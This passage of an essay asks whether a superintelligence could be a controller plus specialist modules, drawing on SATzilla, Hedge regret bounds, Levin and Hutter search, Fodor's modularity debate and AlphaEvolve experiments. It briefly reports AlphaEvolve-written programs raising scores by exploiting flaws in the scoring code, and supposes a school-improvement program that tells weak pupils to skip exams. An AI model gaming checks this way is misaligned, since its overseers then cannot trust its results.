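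Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe how they built SATzilla. (This is Frank Hutter, not the Marcus Hutter who devised AIXI.) They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions and ran seven solvers on them, stopping each run after 1,200 seconds. They also computed 48 features of each formula, such as the number of variables and how much progress a short trial search made. For each solver, they then fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of its running time from these features.

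Given a new formula, SATzilla works as follows:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy.
2. If they fail, it computes the features, with a limit of 60 seconds.
3. It predicts how long each solver would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.
4. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best. If the features take too long to compute, it skips the predictions and uses a backup solver.

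The first step is a small portfolio of solvers. Within five seconds, one solver solved 43% of a set that mixed random, handmade and industrial formulas. Computing the features took about 3 seconds on average for random formulas and 14 seconds for industrial ones, while a wrong choice of solver could waste 20 minutes.

Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which more than 30 solvers entered. In the team's own tests on the mixed set, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for the best single solver. On industrial formulas, SATzilla was only about 23% faster than the best single solver. A later version, with more solvers to choose from, averaged 84 seconds on random formulas and solved 97.8% of them, while the best single solver averaged 351 seconds and solved 78.4%. These averages count a failure as 1,200 seconds and leave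 out formulas that none of the available solvers could solve, so they measure only how well SATzilla uses the solvers it has.

Xu and colleagues also found that removing a solver from the set could improve the results. A solver that is rarely the best choice adds little when SATzilla picks it correctly, and SATzilla sometimes picks it by mistake. So a larger set of specialists isn't always better, even if storing the extra ones takes no resources.

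The trade-off objection also applies to the controller. A version of the selector trained on all three types of formula solved 88.0% of the handmade ones, while a version trained for handmade formulas solved 95.6%. The broader version still did much better than the best single solver, which solved 72.4%.

A selector can be simple. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) describes one that finds the past formulas most similar to the new one and picks a solver that did well on them. Nikolić reports that it is more efficient than SATzilla and much simpler. Some companies now use similar selectors to send each question to one of several language models.

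SAT is a favourable case because all the solvers take the same input and answer the same question, and anyone can quickly check a proposed set of values. The builders also had thousands of past formulas to learn from.

### Learning from track records

A controller without past examples can start by trusting all its specialists equally, then adjust that trust as it sees how well each one does. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed, is a simple way to do this. Suppose that 1,000 programs predict each morning whether a share will rise or fall. The controller gives each program a weight of 1, adds up the weights on each side and goes with the heavier side. In the evening, it reduces the weight of every program that was wrong, multiplying it by 1 − ε, where ε is a fraction such as one half.

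Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) contains a short proof that this works. Let N be the number of specialists, L the number of mistakes that the best one makes, and M the number that the controller makes. The weights start with a total of N. Whenever the controller is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to at most 1 − ε/2 of what it was. The best specialist ends with a weight of (1 − ε)<sup>L</sup>, which can't be more than the total. So

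(1 − ε)<sup>L</sup> ≤ N(1 − ε/2)<sup>M</sup>.

If ε is one half, the bound becomes M ≤ 2.41(L + log<sub>2</sub> N). Without knowing in advance which of 1,000 specialists is best, the controller makes at most 24 mistakes if one of them is never wrong, and at most about 265 if the best one is wrong 100 times.

A smaller ε can bring the factor of 2.41 close to 2, but no controller that follows a fixed rule can guarantee less than 2. An opponent who knows the rule can make the share do the opposite of what the controller predicts, so that the controller is wrong every day. If one of its two specialists always predicts a rise and the other always predicts a fall, exactly one of them is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half the days.

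The controller can avoid this by choosing a specialist at random, with each one's chance proportional to its weight. The opponent then can't know what the controller will predict, and the factor of 2 falls to nearly 1. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) confirms that when the best specialist makes many mistakes, the best possible bound is about twice that number for a fixed rule and about the same number for a random one.

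Hedge extends the method from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduce it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He divides his money for each race among them according to how well they have been doing, and hopes to end the season almost as well off as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend. After each round, Hedge multiplies each specialist's weight by e<sup>−η × loss</sup>, where η sets how fast the weights react to losses.

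Regret is how much worse a controller does over time than the best single specialist would have done. If there are T rounds and the controller sets η to √(8 ln N / T), its expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N),

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) restates the result. For 1,000 specialists and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a specialist that suffers the maximum loss in a round loses about 7% of its weight. The bound is √(5,000 × 6.91), or about 186. That is under 2% of the maximum loss per round.

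The number of specialists matters little because the bound depends on its logarithm. Having a million specialists would raise the bound only from 186 to 263. The number of rounds matters much more. With 1,000 specialists, the bound is 18.6% per round after 100 rounds and 0.19% after a million. Freund and Schapire show that the gap closes faster when the best specialist has very little loss.

*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that the bound holds for every possible sequence of losses, so it is often pessimistic in easier cases. The bound guarantees only that Hedge will do nearly as well as its best specialist, which may do badly. It is therefore consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which choosing by track record needs some further assumption.

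Coin flips illustrate both results. Suppose 1,000 programs independently guess 10,000 fair flips. Each is wrong about 5,000 times, but the luckiest will typically be wrong only about 4,840 times. No controller can expect to be wrong fewer than 5,000 times, so its regret is about 160 even though none of the programs has any skill. This is close to the bound of 186, so no other method could lower the bound by much. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) describes Hedge as minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has an essentially better worst-case guarantee.

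### Trying every possible program

Hedge and SATzilla both choose from a list that somebody has written. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method whose list contains every possible program (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). This method, Levin search, is the extreme case of letting specialists take turns. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, giving a program that is *l* bits long a share of 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the computing time, and checks every answer until it finds a correct one.

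If some program of length *l* solves the problem in time *t*, including the time to check its answer, then Levin search solves it in at most 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> does not grow with the size of the problem. Apart from this factor, Levin search is as fast on every problem of this type as the best specialist for that problem, even one that nobody has thought of.

The factor is enormous. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters, and it gets only one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the search time. If it needs one second to run, Levin search could take about three trillion times the age of the universe, unless another program finds the answer first.

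Marcus Hutter found a way to replace this factor with 5. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that starts with an exact specification of a problem and divides its time among three processes:

- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible mathematical proofs. It looks for proofs that some program meets the specification and finishes within some stated time.
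- Another gets 10% and works out what those stated times are for the problem at hand, so that it can tell which program has the shortest.
- The last gets 80% and runs the program that currently has the shortest stated time. It starts with one step and doubles the number at each attempt, switching whenever the others find a faster program.

Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, and let t<sub>p</sub>(x) be a provable limit on its running time for input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

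5 t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub> × (the time needed to calculate t<sub>p</sub>(x)) + c<sub>p</sub>,

where d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> do not depend on x. Hutter's example is the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Nobody knew whether a method existed that needed only about n<sup>2</sup> log n steps for an n-by-n grid. If one does exist, with a proof that it works and is that fast, then Hutter's algorithm is already at most five times slower on large enough grids, although nobody has to discover the method first.

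This result counters the claim that generalists must be much worse than specialists, because one short program is nearly as good as the best provable specialist at every well-defined problem, as long as the problem is large enough. But how large it must be depends on constants such as c<sub>p</sub>, which doubles with every extra bit in the proof because the algorithm has to go through all the shorter proofs first. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, c<sub>p</sub> is more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps, so no computer could ever reach the point at which the factor of 5 mattered.

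Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous", but notes that people have successfully applied Levin search with care. He also says that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Running a company or persuading a voter would be hard to write down as a mathematical function, so the theorem does not cover much of what a superintelligence would have to do.

The two search methods show that a general controller is possible in principle, but they spend nearly all their time on useless programs. SATzilla is practical because it starts with seven good solvers and information about which problem features tend to favour each one. The time a controller needs to choose therefore depends mostly on how much information it starts with about its problems and tools.

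### What the guarantees assume

Hedge's regret bound compares the controller with the best single specialist, which is a low standard when the specialists are good at different problems. In the example with two kinds of problem, the best single specialist averages 50.5 hours, so a controller could have almost no regret and still take about 50 times as long as one that always chose the right specialist.

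If the controller can recognise the kinds of problem, it can keep a separate set of weights for each. It is then held to a higher standard, the best specialist for each kind, but it has to learn about each kind separately. With 1,000 kinds and 10,000 rounds, it sees each kind about ten times, and the total bound rises from 186 to about 5,900, or 59% per round. Bringing the bound back below 2% would take 10 million rounds. To learn much faster, the controller would have to apply experience with one kind of problem to others, as SATzilla does by using the same features in its equations for every formula.

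A combination of specialists can also beat the best one. Yevgeny Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to consulting several doctors. If three doctors are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If no two of them are ever wrong about the same patient, the vote is always right. But if they all trained at the same school and make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help. A majority vote can even be wrong more often than the average doctor, though never more than twice as often. A regret bound limits how much worse a controller can do than one specialist. The controller can still do better than that specialist, but the bound doesn't provide a way to find a good combination.

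Hedge also needs to know every specialist's loss after each round, including the losses of those it did not follow. Share-price forecasts can all be checked in the evening, but a hospital that chooses one treatment never learns how the patient would have done on the others. If the controller sees only the results of the specialist it used, the best possible bound on its regret grows with the square root of N instead of the square root of log N. With 100 times as many specialists, it then needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round. Running every specialist each time would restore the missing information in some cases, but selection was supposed to avoid that extra work.

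The feedback must also come soon enough to be useful. At one decision a day, 10,000 rounds take 27 years. A controller that chooses among plans for the next decade will see very few results before it has to choose again.

Regret is measured in multiples of the largest possible loss in a single round, so if one bad decision can cost $10 million, a regret bound of 186 allows for $1.86 billion in extra losses. This may be acceptable for a business that makes 10,000 such decisions, but not for one that could go bankrupt from a single bad decision.

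All these guarantees except those of Levin and Hutter take the specialists as given. If the specialists are 1,000 chess engines and the task is to translate a poem, the controller can have zero regret and still fail to translate it.

The specialists' results must also be comparable. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* said that weighted majority is known to be the best way to combine experts. Someone replied that the hard part is combining algorithms from different areas, such as one that handles social relations and one that predicts the stock market. The Hedge algorithm can compare such programs if somebody supplies a common measure of loss, but it cannot combine a judgement about a friendship and a price forecast into one plan.

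## Must the controller itself be generally intelligent?

The most serious objection to the fixed toolbox is that it only moves general intelligence into the controller. A controller that weighed a friendship against a share price would have to know something about both. If it must know enough law, medicine and plumbing to tell which of them a problem calls for, and then combine the answers, it may need to be the all-round mind that the critics consider impossible.

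Building the controller out of specialists doesn't obviously help, because something would then have to decide which specialist should choose, and that part would need a controller too. The regress seems to stop only at a part that can deal with anything.

Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the same question for human minds since the 1980s. Defenders of "massive modularity" believe that every part of the mind is specialised, including the parts that reason and plan, while their opponents believe that some of it must be general. Neither side was trying to design a machine, so some of their arguments apply to the toolbox much better than others.

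### Fodor's modules

The dispute began with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who used "module" more strictly than engineers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features he expected of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. A module needs most of these to some degree. The most important is informational encapsulation, meaning that the module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind.

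Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the direction of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because the part of the mind that handles vision cannot use the measurement.

A chess engine is encapsulated too. It can use the position and perhaps a stored book of openings, but not the fact that its opponent has to catch a train in ten minutes. Encapsulation also helps make a module fast, since the module has less information to process.

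Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules, but that central thought, which includes deciding what to believe and what to do, does not. His first reason was that anything you know could turn out to be relevant to a belief, so even botany might bear on astronomy if somebody could find the connection. His second was that how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on everything else you believe, for example on whether the new belief would make the whole set simpler. An encapsulated module can't check for either, because it has access to only a limited part of what you know.

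In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2005) defends specialised faculties against Fodor, but one of his examples illustrates the problem well. In his example, a discovery about radioactive decay could change the estimated age of cave paintings. That could change our view of how early people began to make art, then of whether all cultures have it, and finally of what art is. A system with separate physics and art modules would miss these implications unless some part of it could detect that the new dates were relevant to both.

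Current AI systems combine knowledge from distant fields, so Fodor was too pessimistic about what computers could do. But this doesn't show that a set of narrow modules could do the same.

One answer to Fodor is to relax the definition of a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows modules to use some outside information, as long as they cannot use all of it. Richard Samuels argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a system can have access to everything without reading everything. Pinker's example is an internet search engine, which works out in advance which words appear on which pages and how the pages link to each other. It can then find the most relevant page on the whole Web without going through every page again.

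A controller could keep a similar index of what its specialists know. The index would connect the physics module to the art module if both had records mentioning cave paintings. It would be much less useful for finding a connection between botany and astronomy that nobody had yet put into words, and a system far better than people at science would need to find connections like that.

### The input problem

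In 2000 Fodor published a further argument, which he called the input problem, against massive modularity. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, gives a short version. Before a module can work on something, some process has to determine that it is the right kind of input. This process has to pick the module's inputs out of a wider range of things, so it must be less specialised than the module. Giving every module its own selector only postpones the problem, because the selectors need inputs as well.

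Fodor's simplest example is a mind with one module for triangles and another for squares. Something has to send each shape to the right module, so it must be able to handle both shapes. A more realistic example is the module that some psychologists believe people have for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. The module is useful only if it switches on when people are making some kind of exchange, and Fodor said that nobody knew how a mind could recognise one. Pinker replied that psychologists had known of some simple cues since the 1940s, when Fritz Heider showed that people automatically see certain patterns of moving dots as characters who help or hurt each other.

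The input problem threatens massive modularity because that theory allows no general part. The modular reply to critics of superintelligence includes a controller from the start, so it can accept Fodor's conclusion without contradiction. The important question is how much the controller has to understand. The part that sorts triangles from squares handles a wider range of inputs than either module, but it only needs to count corners. A postal worker can sort letters on every subject by reading the postcodes. SATzilla chooses its solvers using equations that could not solve a formula themselves.

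Wilson also thinks Fodor's argument shows at most that some parts of the mind are less modular than others. It even implies that the senses, which come first in the chain, should be the least modular parts, although they are Fodor's best examples of modules. Wilson attributes this to Fodor considering only what goes into each mechanism. A mechanism that accepts a narrow range of inputs can still produce many different outputs, and so supply many different modules.

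Engineers could build a controller from small tests. Ten yes-or-no questions can route a problem to any of 1,024 specialists, and no single test would require an understanding of the specialists' fields. But the questions are hard to answer when a problem arrives without a label. Suppose someone writes, "My landlord has changed the locks and my insulin is in the fridge." The message looks like a question for the legal specialist, but the medical problem is more urgent. Recognising this requires knowing what insulin is for and that a person who is locked out cannot get to the fridge.

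Fodor believed that choosing whom to ask is often as hard as answering the question. Pinker quotes his example of someone who is wondering whether to invest in potato futures and hears that Jones recommends them. The investor must then decide how much to trust Jones's advice, which may depend on who Jones is, what the market is doing and much else. Pinker answers that people are not very good at this, and invest because a brother-in-law suggested it or a stranger on the telephone sounded confident. He thinks people rely on rules of thumb that are often wrong, so a theory of the mind doesn't have to explain an ability to judge advice reliably that people don't have.

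This is a reasonable answer about people, but it helps the toolbox less, because a superintelligence has to be much better than people at investing. A controller that chose its advisers as badly as we do would waste its specialists' skill. But a machine can choose better by looking up how Jones's last thousand recommendations turned out, which requires no knowledge of potatoes. The regret bounds for Hedge show how well this can work when there are many comparable results. Fodor's point is much stronger for decisions that come up only once.

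*On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly argues that there is nothing contradictory about a mind made only of modules, and that getting inputs to the right place is a practical difficulty for any kind of mind. A single general mind also has to work out what kind of problem it is facing, but it may recover from a mistake more easily. For example, a lawyer who reads the message about the locks can notice the word "insulin", which a module that knows only housing law would miss.

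### Letting the specialists choose

Some defenders of massive modularity think the mind needs no router. The anthropologist Clark Barrett compares modules with enzymes, the molecules that carry out chemical reactions in living cells. Many kinds of enzyme float in the same mixture, and each binds only to molecules that fit its shape, so nothing has to direct the molecules to the right enzyme. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, add the example of eyes and ears. Light and sound reach both, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound.

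Barrett set out the idea at more length in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*. Each module takes information that fits it from a common pool, processes it, and returns the result to the pool, where other modules may pick it up. Modules can also tag information, which changes how other modules treat it.

Programmers could copy this design fairly directly. The system would post each problem where every specialist could see it, and the chess engine would respond only to chess positions. Having every specialist check each problem need not take long, because even 1,000 one-millisecond checks run one after another would take only a second.

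But the enzyme model has an important weakness when applied to a superintelligence. Barrett and Kurzban accept that modules recognise their inputs by form, since brain tissue has no access to what the information means. Hung (2014), in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes*, objects that higher thought must also be sensitive to meaning, and that the model's way of avoiding the regress has a serious drawback. A chess position has a standard form, but requests for legal, medical and business advice all arrive as ordinary sentences, so specialists that checked only the form would all respond to the message about the landlord.

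Each specialist would have to understand ordinary language and much about everyday life to respond only when it was needed. The builders would then have replaced the general controller with some general knowledge in every specialist.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* suggests another way to do without a central chooser. Modules compete for limited mental resources, and the most noticeable information tends to win. In Sperber's example, you wake up, see a wet street and infer that it has rained. On the first day of the month, however, the street may be wet because someone has washed it. If you have both the date and the wet street in mind, the memory of the monthly washing becomes more noticeable and may stop you from inferring rain, without any part of your mind having to decide that the date was relevant. Sperber calls this a vague line of investigation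 and says only that Fodor has not ruled it out.

In a machine, specialists could bid for computing time based on estimates of how much each could contribute. The bids would have to be accurate, or a specialist that always reported full confidence would win every time. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested making specialised programs report more uncertainty the further a question is from their area. This is sensible, but a program can do it only if it can tell how far away the question is. A housing-law module might report high confidence about the landlord message because the part it understood was easy.

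### A common language

The controller has to start the right specialists and then combine their results. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers proposes that people combine results with language. On his account, the language faculty is itself a module, but it receives the results of many others and can join them in one sentence. For example, if one module's result is that a toy is in the corner to the right of a long wall, and another's is that the wall is blue, grammar makes it easy to merge these into a sentence about "the long blue wall". The person then says the sentence in inner speech, and the mind treats it like heard speech. All the modules receive the combined thought and can work on it again.

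This reply to Fodor applies to a designed system better than the others do. Engineers can make very different programs write their results in English, and any specialised module that reads English can then use those results. Some information will be lost. A chess engine, for example, cannot easily put its comparison of millions of positions into a paragraph.

But putting two facts in one sentence, such as a patient's diagnosis and a hospital's budget, doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other. Besides grammar, Carruthers proposes a part of the mind that invents new suppositions, and principles for choosing the best explanation, which he thinks people could develop from the ways they judge what others tell them. These additions apply to a very wide range of subjects, even if each is simple.

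Carruthers and Pinker also argue that Fodor made the problem look too hard by comparing everyday thought with science. A scientific theory is the work of thousands of people over many years, using books and instruments, and one person thinking for a minute does not have to match it. This objection doesn't help with a superintelligence, which has to be good at science too.

Science is an encouraging example of how specialists can work together. Nobody who runs it understands all of it, yet scientists share results across fields through journals, conferences and criticism from colleagues. But it is weaker evidence for a system of narrow modules, because scientists are themselves generally intelligent. A botanist can read a newspaper article about astronomy and notice that it matters to botany.

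### Planning a voyage

A reader of Armstrong's 2014 post offered a good test of integration. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to decide how to divide their time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists could advise on each job, but something has to weigh the jobs against each other.

Sometimes this takes only arithmetic. Suppose there are four months before the voyage, each job needs at least one of them, and the specialists make these estimates:

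| Job | Chance of success with one month | Chance of success with two months |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing the ships | 60% | 90% |
| Finding a good crew | 80% | 90% |

If the three jobs are independent and all of them have to succeed, the controller can multiply their chances to get the overall chance of success. Spending the extra month on money gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. Spending it on the ships gives 29%, and spending it on the crew gives 22%. The controller should therefore choose money, and it can work this out without knowing anything about kings or ships.

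Now suppose a second month at court would succeed by persuading the king to pay for a larger fleet. There would be more ships to prepare and more sailors to find, still with one month for each job. If the chances for ships and crew fell to 40% and 60%, the whole plan's chance of success would be only 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 17%, and the controller should have spent the extra month on the ships.

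Each specialist gave a correct answer about the fleet it had been told to expect. The controller had to realise that raising more money would change the question for the other two, and ask them again. For that it needed a rough idea of how money, ships and sailors affect each other, but not how to caulk a hull.

### Armstrong's numbers

Armstrong doubted that people could combine very different kinds of intelligence well. He pointed out that people and computers often work together clumsily, and that institutions have blind spots despite their members' varied skills. Computers that understand ordinary language have since made the first problem less severe. He then added a simple model to the post to show how much the combining might matter.

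In the model, a system has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Armstrong chose a product because another commenter had suggested, on evolutionary grounds, that a creature with one very weak ability would lose to a more balanced one. The table gives the power of several systems. The first three are Armstrong's examples of systems that might take equal effort to build, and the last shows what perfect joining would achieve.

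| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised system | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, perfectly joined | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

The badly joined pair, a social specialist and a spatial one, is less powerful than either specialist alone, while the perfectly joined pair is 20 times as powerful as one specialist. The pair's power therefore depends on how well the builders can join them. If both specialists keep the same share of their skill, the pair matches a single specialist when 5*x*<sup>2</sup> = 2,500, where *x* is the score each one keeps, so each must keep a score of at least about 22. If each keeps a score of 50, the pair has a power of 12,500, five times that of a single specialist.

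The losses multiply as the number of skills grows. If joining lowers every skill's score by 10%, a system with ten skills keeps 35% of the power it would have with perfect joining, and one with 50 skills keeps about 0.5%. If the model is right, this counts against a superintelligence made of hundreds of modules. But multiplying the scores assumes that every skill is essential to everything the system does. Proving a theorem may require only two or three specialists, and the system would then lose very little by connecting the others badly. Armstrong also did not measure any of the scores, and said only that such poor joining did not seem impossible.

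### Can planning be a speciality?

Long-term planning is harder than most tasks to give to a specialised module, because the planner may itself have to be generally intelligent. A chess program can plan with a narrow model, since the rules determine everything that can happen on the board. A 20-year plan for a country could affect prices, laws, family life and the weather, and all of these could affect the plan. The planner therefore needs an accurate model of almost everything and a way to find actions that lead to the goal. A system with both would be very close to a general intelligence, even if its builders called it a planning module.

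The planner could instead keep no detailed model of its own and query the specialist modules about what each step would do. With ten steps and 1,000 specialists, querying every specialist about every step takes 10,000 queries, which a computer could easily manage. A machine with enough time can thus deal with part of Fodor's problem by brute force, because it can query the botany module without first guessing whether botany is relevant.

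Combinations are much harder to check. A thousand specialists form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of them might reveal an effect that no single specialist would detect. The larger fleet was one such effect. The planner has to pick out the combinations worth examining, so it needs at least a rough model of how the fields affect each other.

A rough model of each specialist's field will often be enough for the controller, but sometimes the details matter. For example, a rumour that a psychologist considers harmless could cause a run on a bank that an economist considers safe. A controller with only a rough model of both fields might never ask the two specialists to share what they know.

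### A thin layer or a general mind?

The objection shows that a fixed toolbox does not avoid the need for generality altogether. Some part of the system, or several parts together, must be able to recognise problems of every kind and represent roughly how different fields are connected.

The controller may not need to be good at everything. It could be a thin layer of general intelligence that knows a little about each field and leaves the difficult work to the specialists. Samuels proposed something similar for human minds. He doubted that a large collection of specialised devices would solve problems more easily than a few general devices with a library of specialised programs. Armstrong also concluded that the most effective AI might combine a "bare minimum" of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area. If a thin layer is enough, the critics' claim that no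 mind can excel at everything does not rule out a superintelligence of this kind, because none of its parts would need to excel at everything.

Evidence from human minds doesn't settle how generally intelligent the controller must be. The correlation between people's different mental abilities suggests that those abilities depend largely on a general mechanism, but separate modules that share some of their parts could produce the same pattern. Brain damage can remove the ability to recognise faces and leave most other abilities intact, but there is little evidence of such selective losses in high-level reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for instance, that people who have trouble reasoning about social exchanges have other social difficulties too.

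Researchers could get better evidence from AI systems by giving the same specialists to a small controller and a large one, and also testing each controller alone. Developers who use a small model to direct larger ones already have much of what they need to run this experiment. The invented scores below show two possible results.

| | Small controller alone | Small controller with specialists | Large controller alone | Large controller with specialists |
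|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thin layer is enough | 10 | 85 | 30 | 88 |
| The controller has to be a general mind | 10 | 40 | 80 | 88 |

In the first row, most of the performance comes from the specialists, and a better controller adds little. In the second, the small controller cannot use the specialists well, and the large one performs almost as well without them. The last column is the same in both rows, so a high score from the complete system does not show which kind of system it is.

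If each problem in the test clearly belongs to one specialist, even a very simple controller will do well. The test should therefore include problems like the voyage, where one specialist's answer changes the question for another. It should also include specialists from a field the controller was not trained on, with only a short description of what each can do. A controller that needed thousands of new examples before it could use them would rely on its builders for part of its generality.

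## Could the system build the specialists it lacks?

A system with a fixed set of specialists has no way to solve a problem that none of them can handle. The reply's fourth premise is that the system can supply the missing specialist, either by building a tool or by applying a single learning method to the new task. But making a specialist takes time and computing power, and the system has to determine what to make.

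### Writing a chess program for the match

In the foom dispute, defenders of the reply imagined a superintelligence that writes a chess program and gives it most of its computing power. If it kept back only a little, it would play almost as well as the same program running alone with all the power. Suppose that doubling a chess program's computing power adds 70 points to its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. A system that keeps back 1% to watch the spectators then loses about one point, because 70 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.99) ≈ 1, and would score about 49.9% against the program running alone instead of 50%. Keeping back 10% would lower its score to about 48.5%.

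This calculation leaves out the work of writing the program. A rival that already has a chess program has a large advantage if the match starts in ten minutes, but hardly any if the system has a month to prepare.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested a modest version of the argument. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model made by Google, the written rules of a game and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that implemented the rules, and automatic tests compared the program's output with the records. Whenever a test failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The researchers then used the program with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that chooses moves by trying out many possible continuations and spending more time on those that have gone well.

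The team compared this system with the same language model choosing its moves directly. They used ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. The system that wrote its own program beat or matched the language model in nine of the ten. In the five games without hidden information, it won every matchup against the model and played about as well as the same search did when given a correct copy of the rules.

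So a general system can play much better by building a tool than by relying on its own judgement. But the experiment did not include the best dedicated backgammon program, so it doesn't show that a quickly built tool can match a highly developed one. The system failed to learn gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring. Its program still failed about a fifth of the tests after 500 requests to the language model, while a small version of poker had needed only four or five requests.

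### What a new specialist costs

To add a specialist, a system has to recognise that it needs one, specify the task, write or train the specialist, test it and store it.

Storage is usually the smallest requirement, since a short program takes up a few kilobytes. Writing the program can be cheap. For *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) ran a long series of experiments with game programs like those of Lehrach and colleagues and spent about $2 in total on language models. One of these programs helped a search method beat the language model 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a search method can use a correct game program without further training.

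Training a neural network often takes a lot of computing power, so the system has to consider how often it will use the result. If a specialist takes three hours to make and saves nine minutes each time, it breaks even after 20 uses. For a question that comes up once, the system may do better to give a mediocre answer with the abilities it already has.

A system that keeps losing at a new game can easily recognise that it needs a new specialist, but some failures go unnoticed. A doctor who misdiagnoses a rare disease may never hear what happened to the patient, and a system in the same position would have no reason to build a specialist in that disease.

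Specifying the task can be difficult even in mathematics, where goals are unusually clear. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months. They often began with a clear objective but learned only along the way how to state it in a form the system could use. Some programs raised their scores in meaningless ways, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring code mishandled. A full run can take several days and thousands of requests to a language model, so a badly specified task wastes a lot of computing time.

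Outside mathematics, the goal may be unclear. Suppose a city asks for a program that improves its schools. If the scoring code measures exam results, the program may recommend that weak pupils skip the exam. Someone has to notice that this isn't what the city wanted.

Testing is easy when a computer can run a specialist thousands of times and score each run immediately, but rare events make it much harder. Aguilar Martín studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A program that lacked the rule could pass every test if no test game used it. That program was right about at least 98% of the positions that the search visited, yet it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

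Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

harm = *c* × (1 − *r*)<sup>N</sup>

Here *c* is the performance lost if the rule is missing, *r* is the chance that a random test game triggers it, and N is the number of test games. In this example *c* is 9.1 percentage points and *r* is 0.025. With 20 test games, there is a 60% chance that none triggers the rule, so the expected harm is about 5.5 points.

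The number of tests needed rises quickly as the event becomes rarer:

| Chance that a test triggers the event | Tests needed for a 99% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 182 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million |

Banking crises are too rare for a system to learn from millions of examples, as a computer can by playing 4.6 million quick games. Slow feedback also limits learning. If each test takes a day, 182 consecutive tests take six months and 4,603 take more than 12 years.

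More examples did not repair the faulty programs. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing rule from example games. Better tests did help in another game, where a program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a trusted strong player exposed the error. This solution is less useful for a task that nobody can yet do well, because no trusted player exists to learn from.

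### AlphaZero

The single learning method avoids much of the work of designing each specialist. Its best-known success is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess.) AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network whose settings are random. Given a position *s*, the network produces

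(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*),

where **p** gives a probability for each move, *v* is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and θ stands for the network's adjustable settings. AlphaZero then improves by playing against itself:

1. In each position, it runs a tree search. The search favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often.
2. The number of times the search tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, which AlphaZero uses to choose its move.
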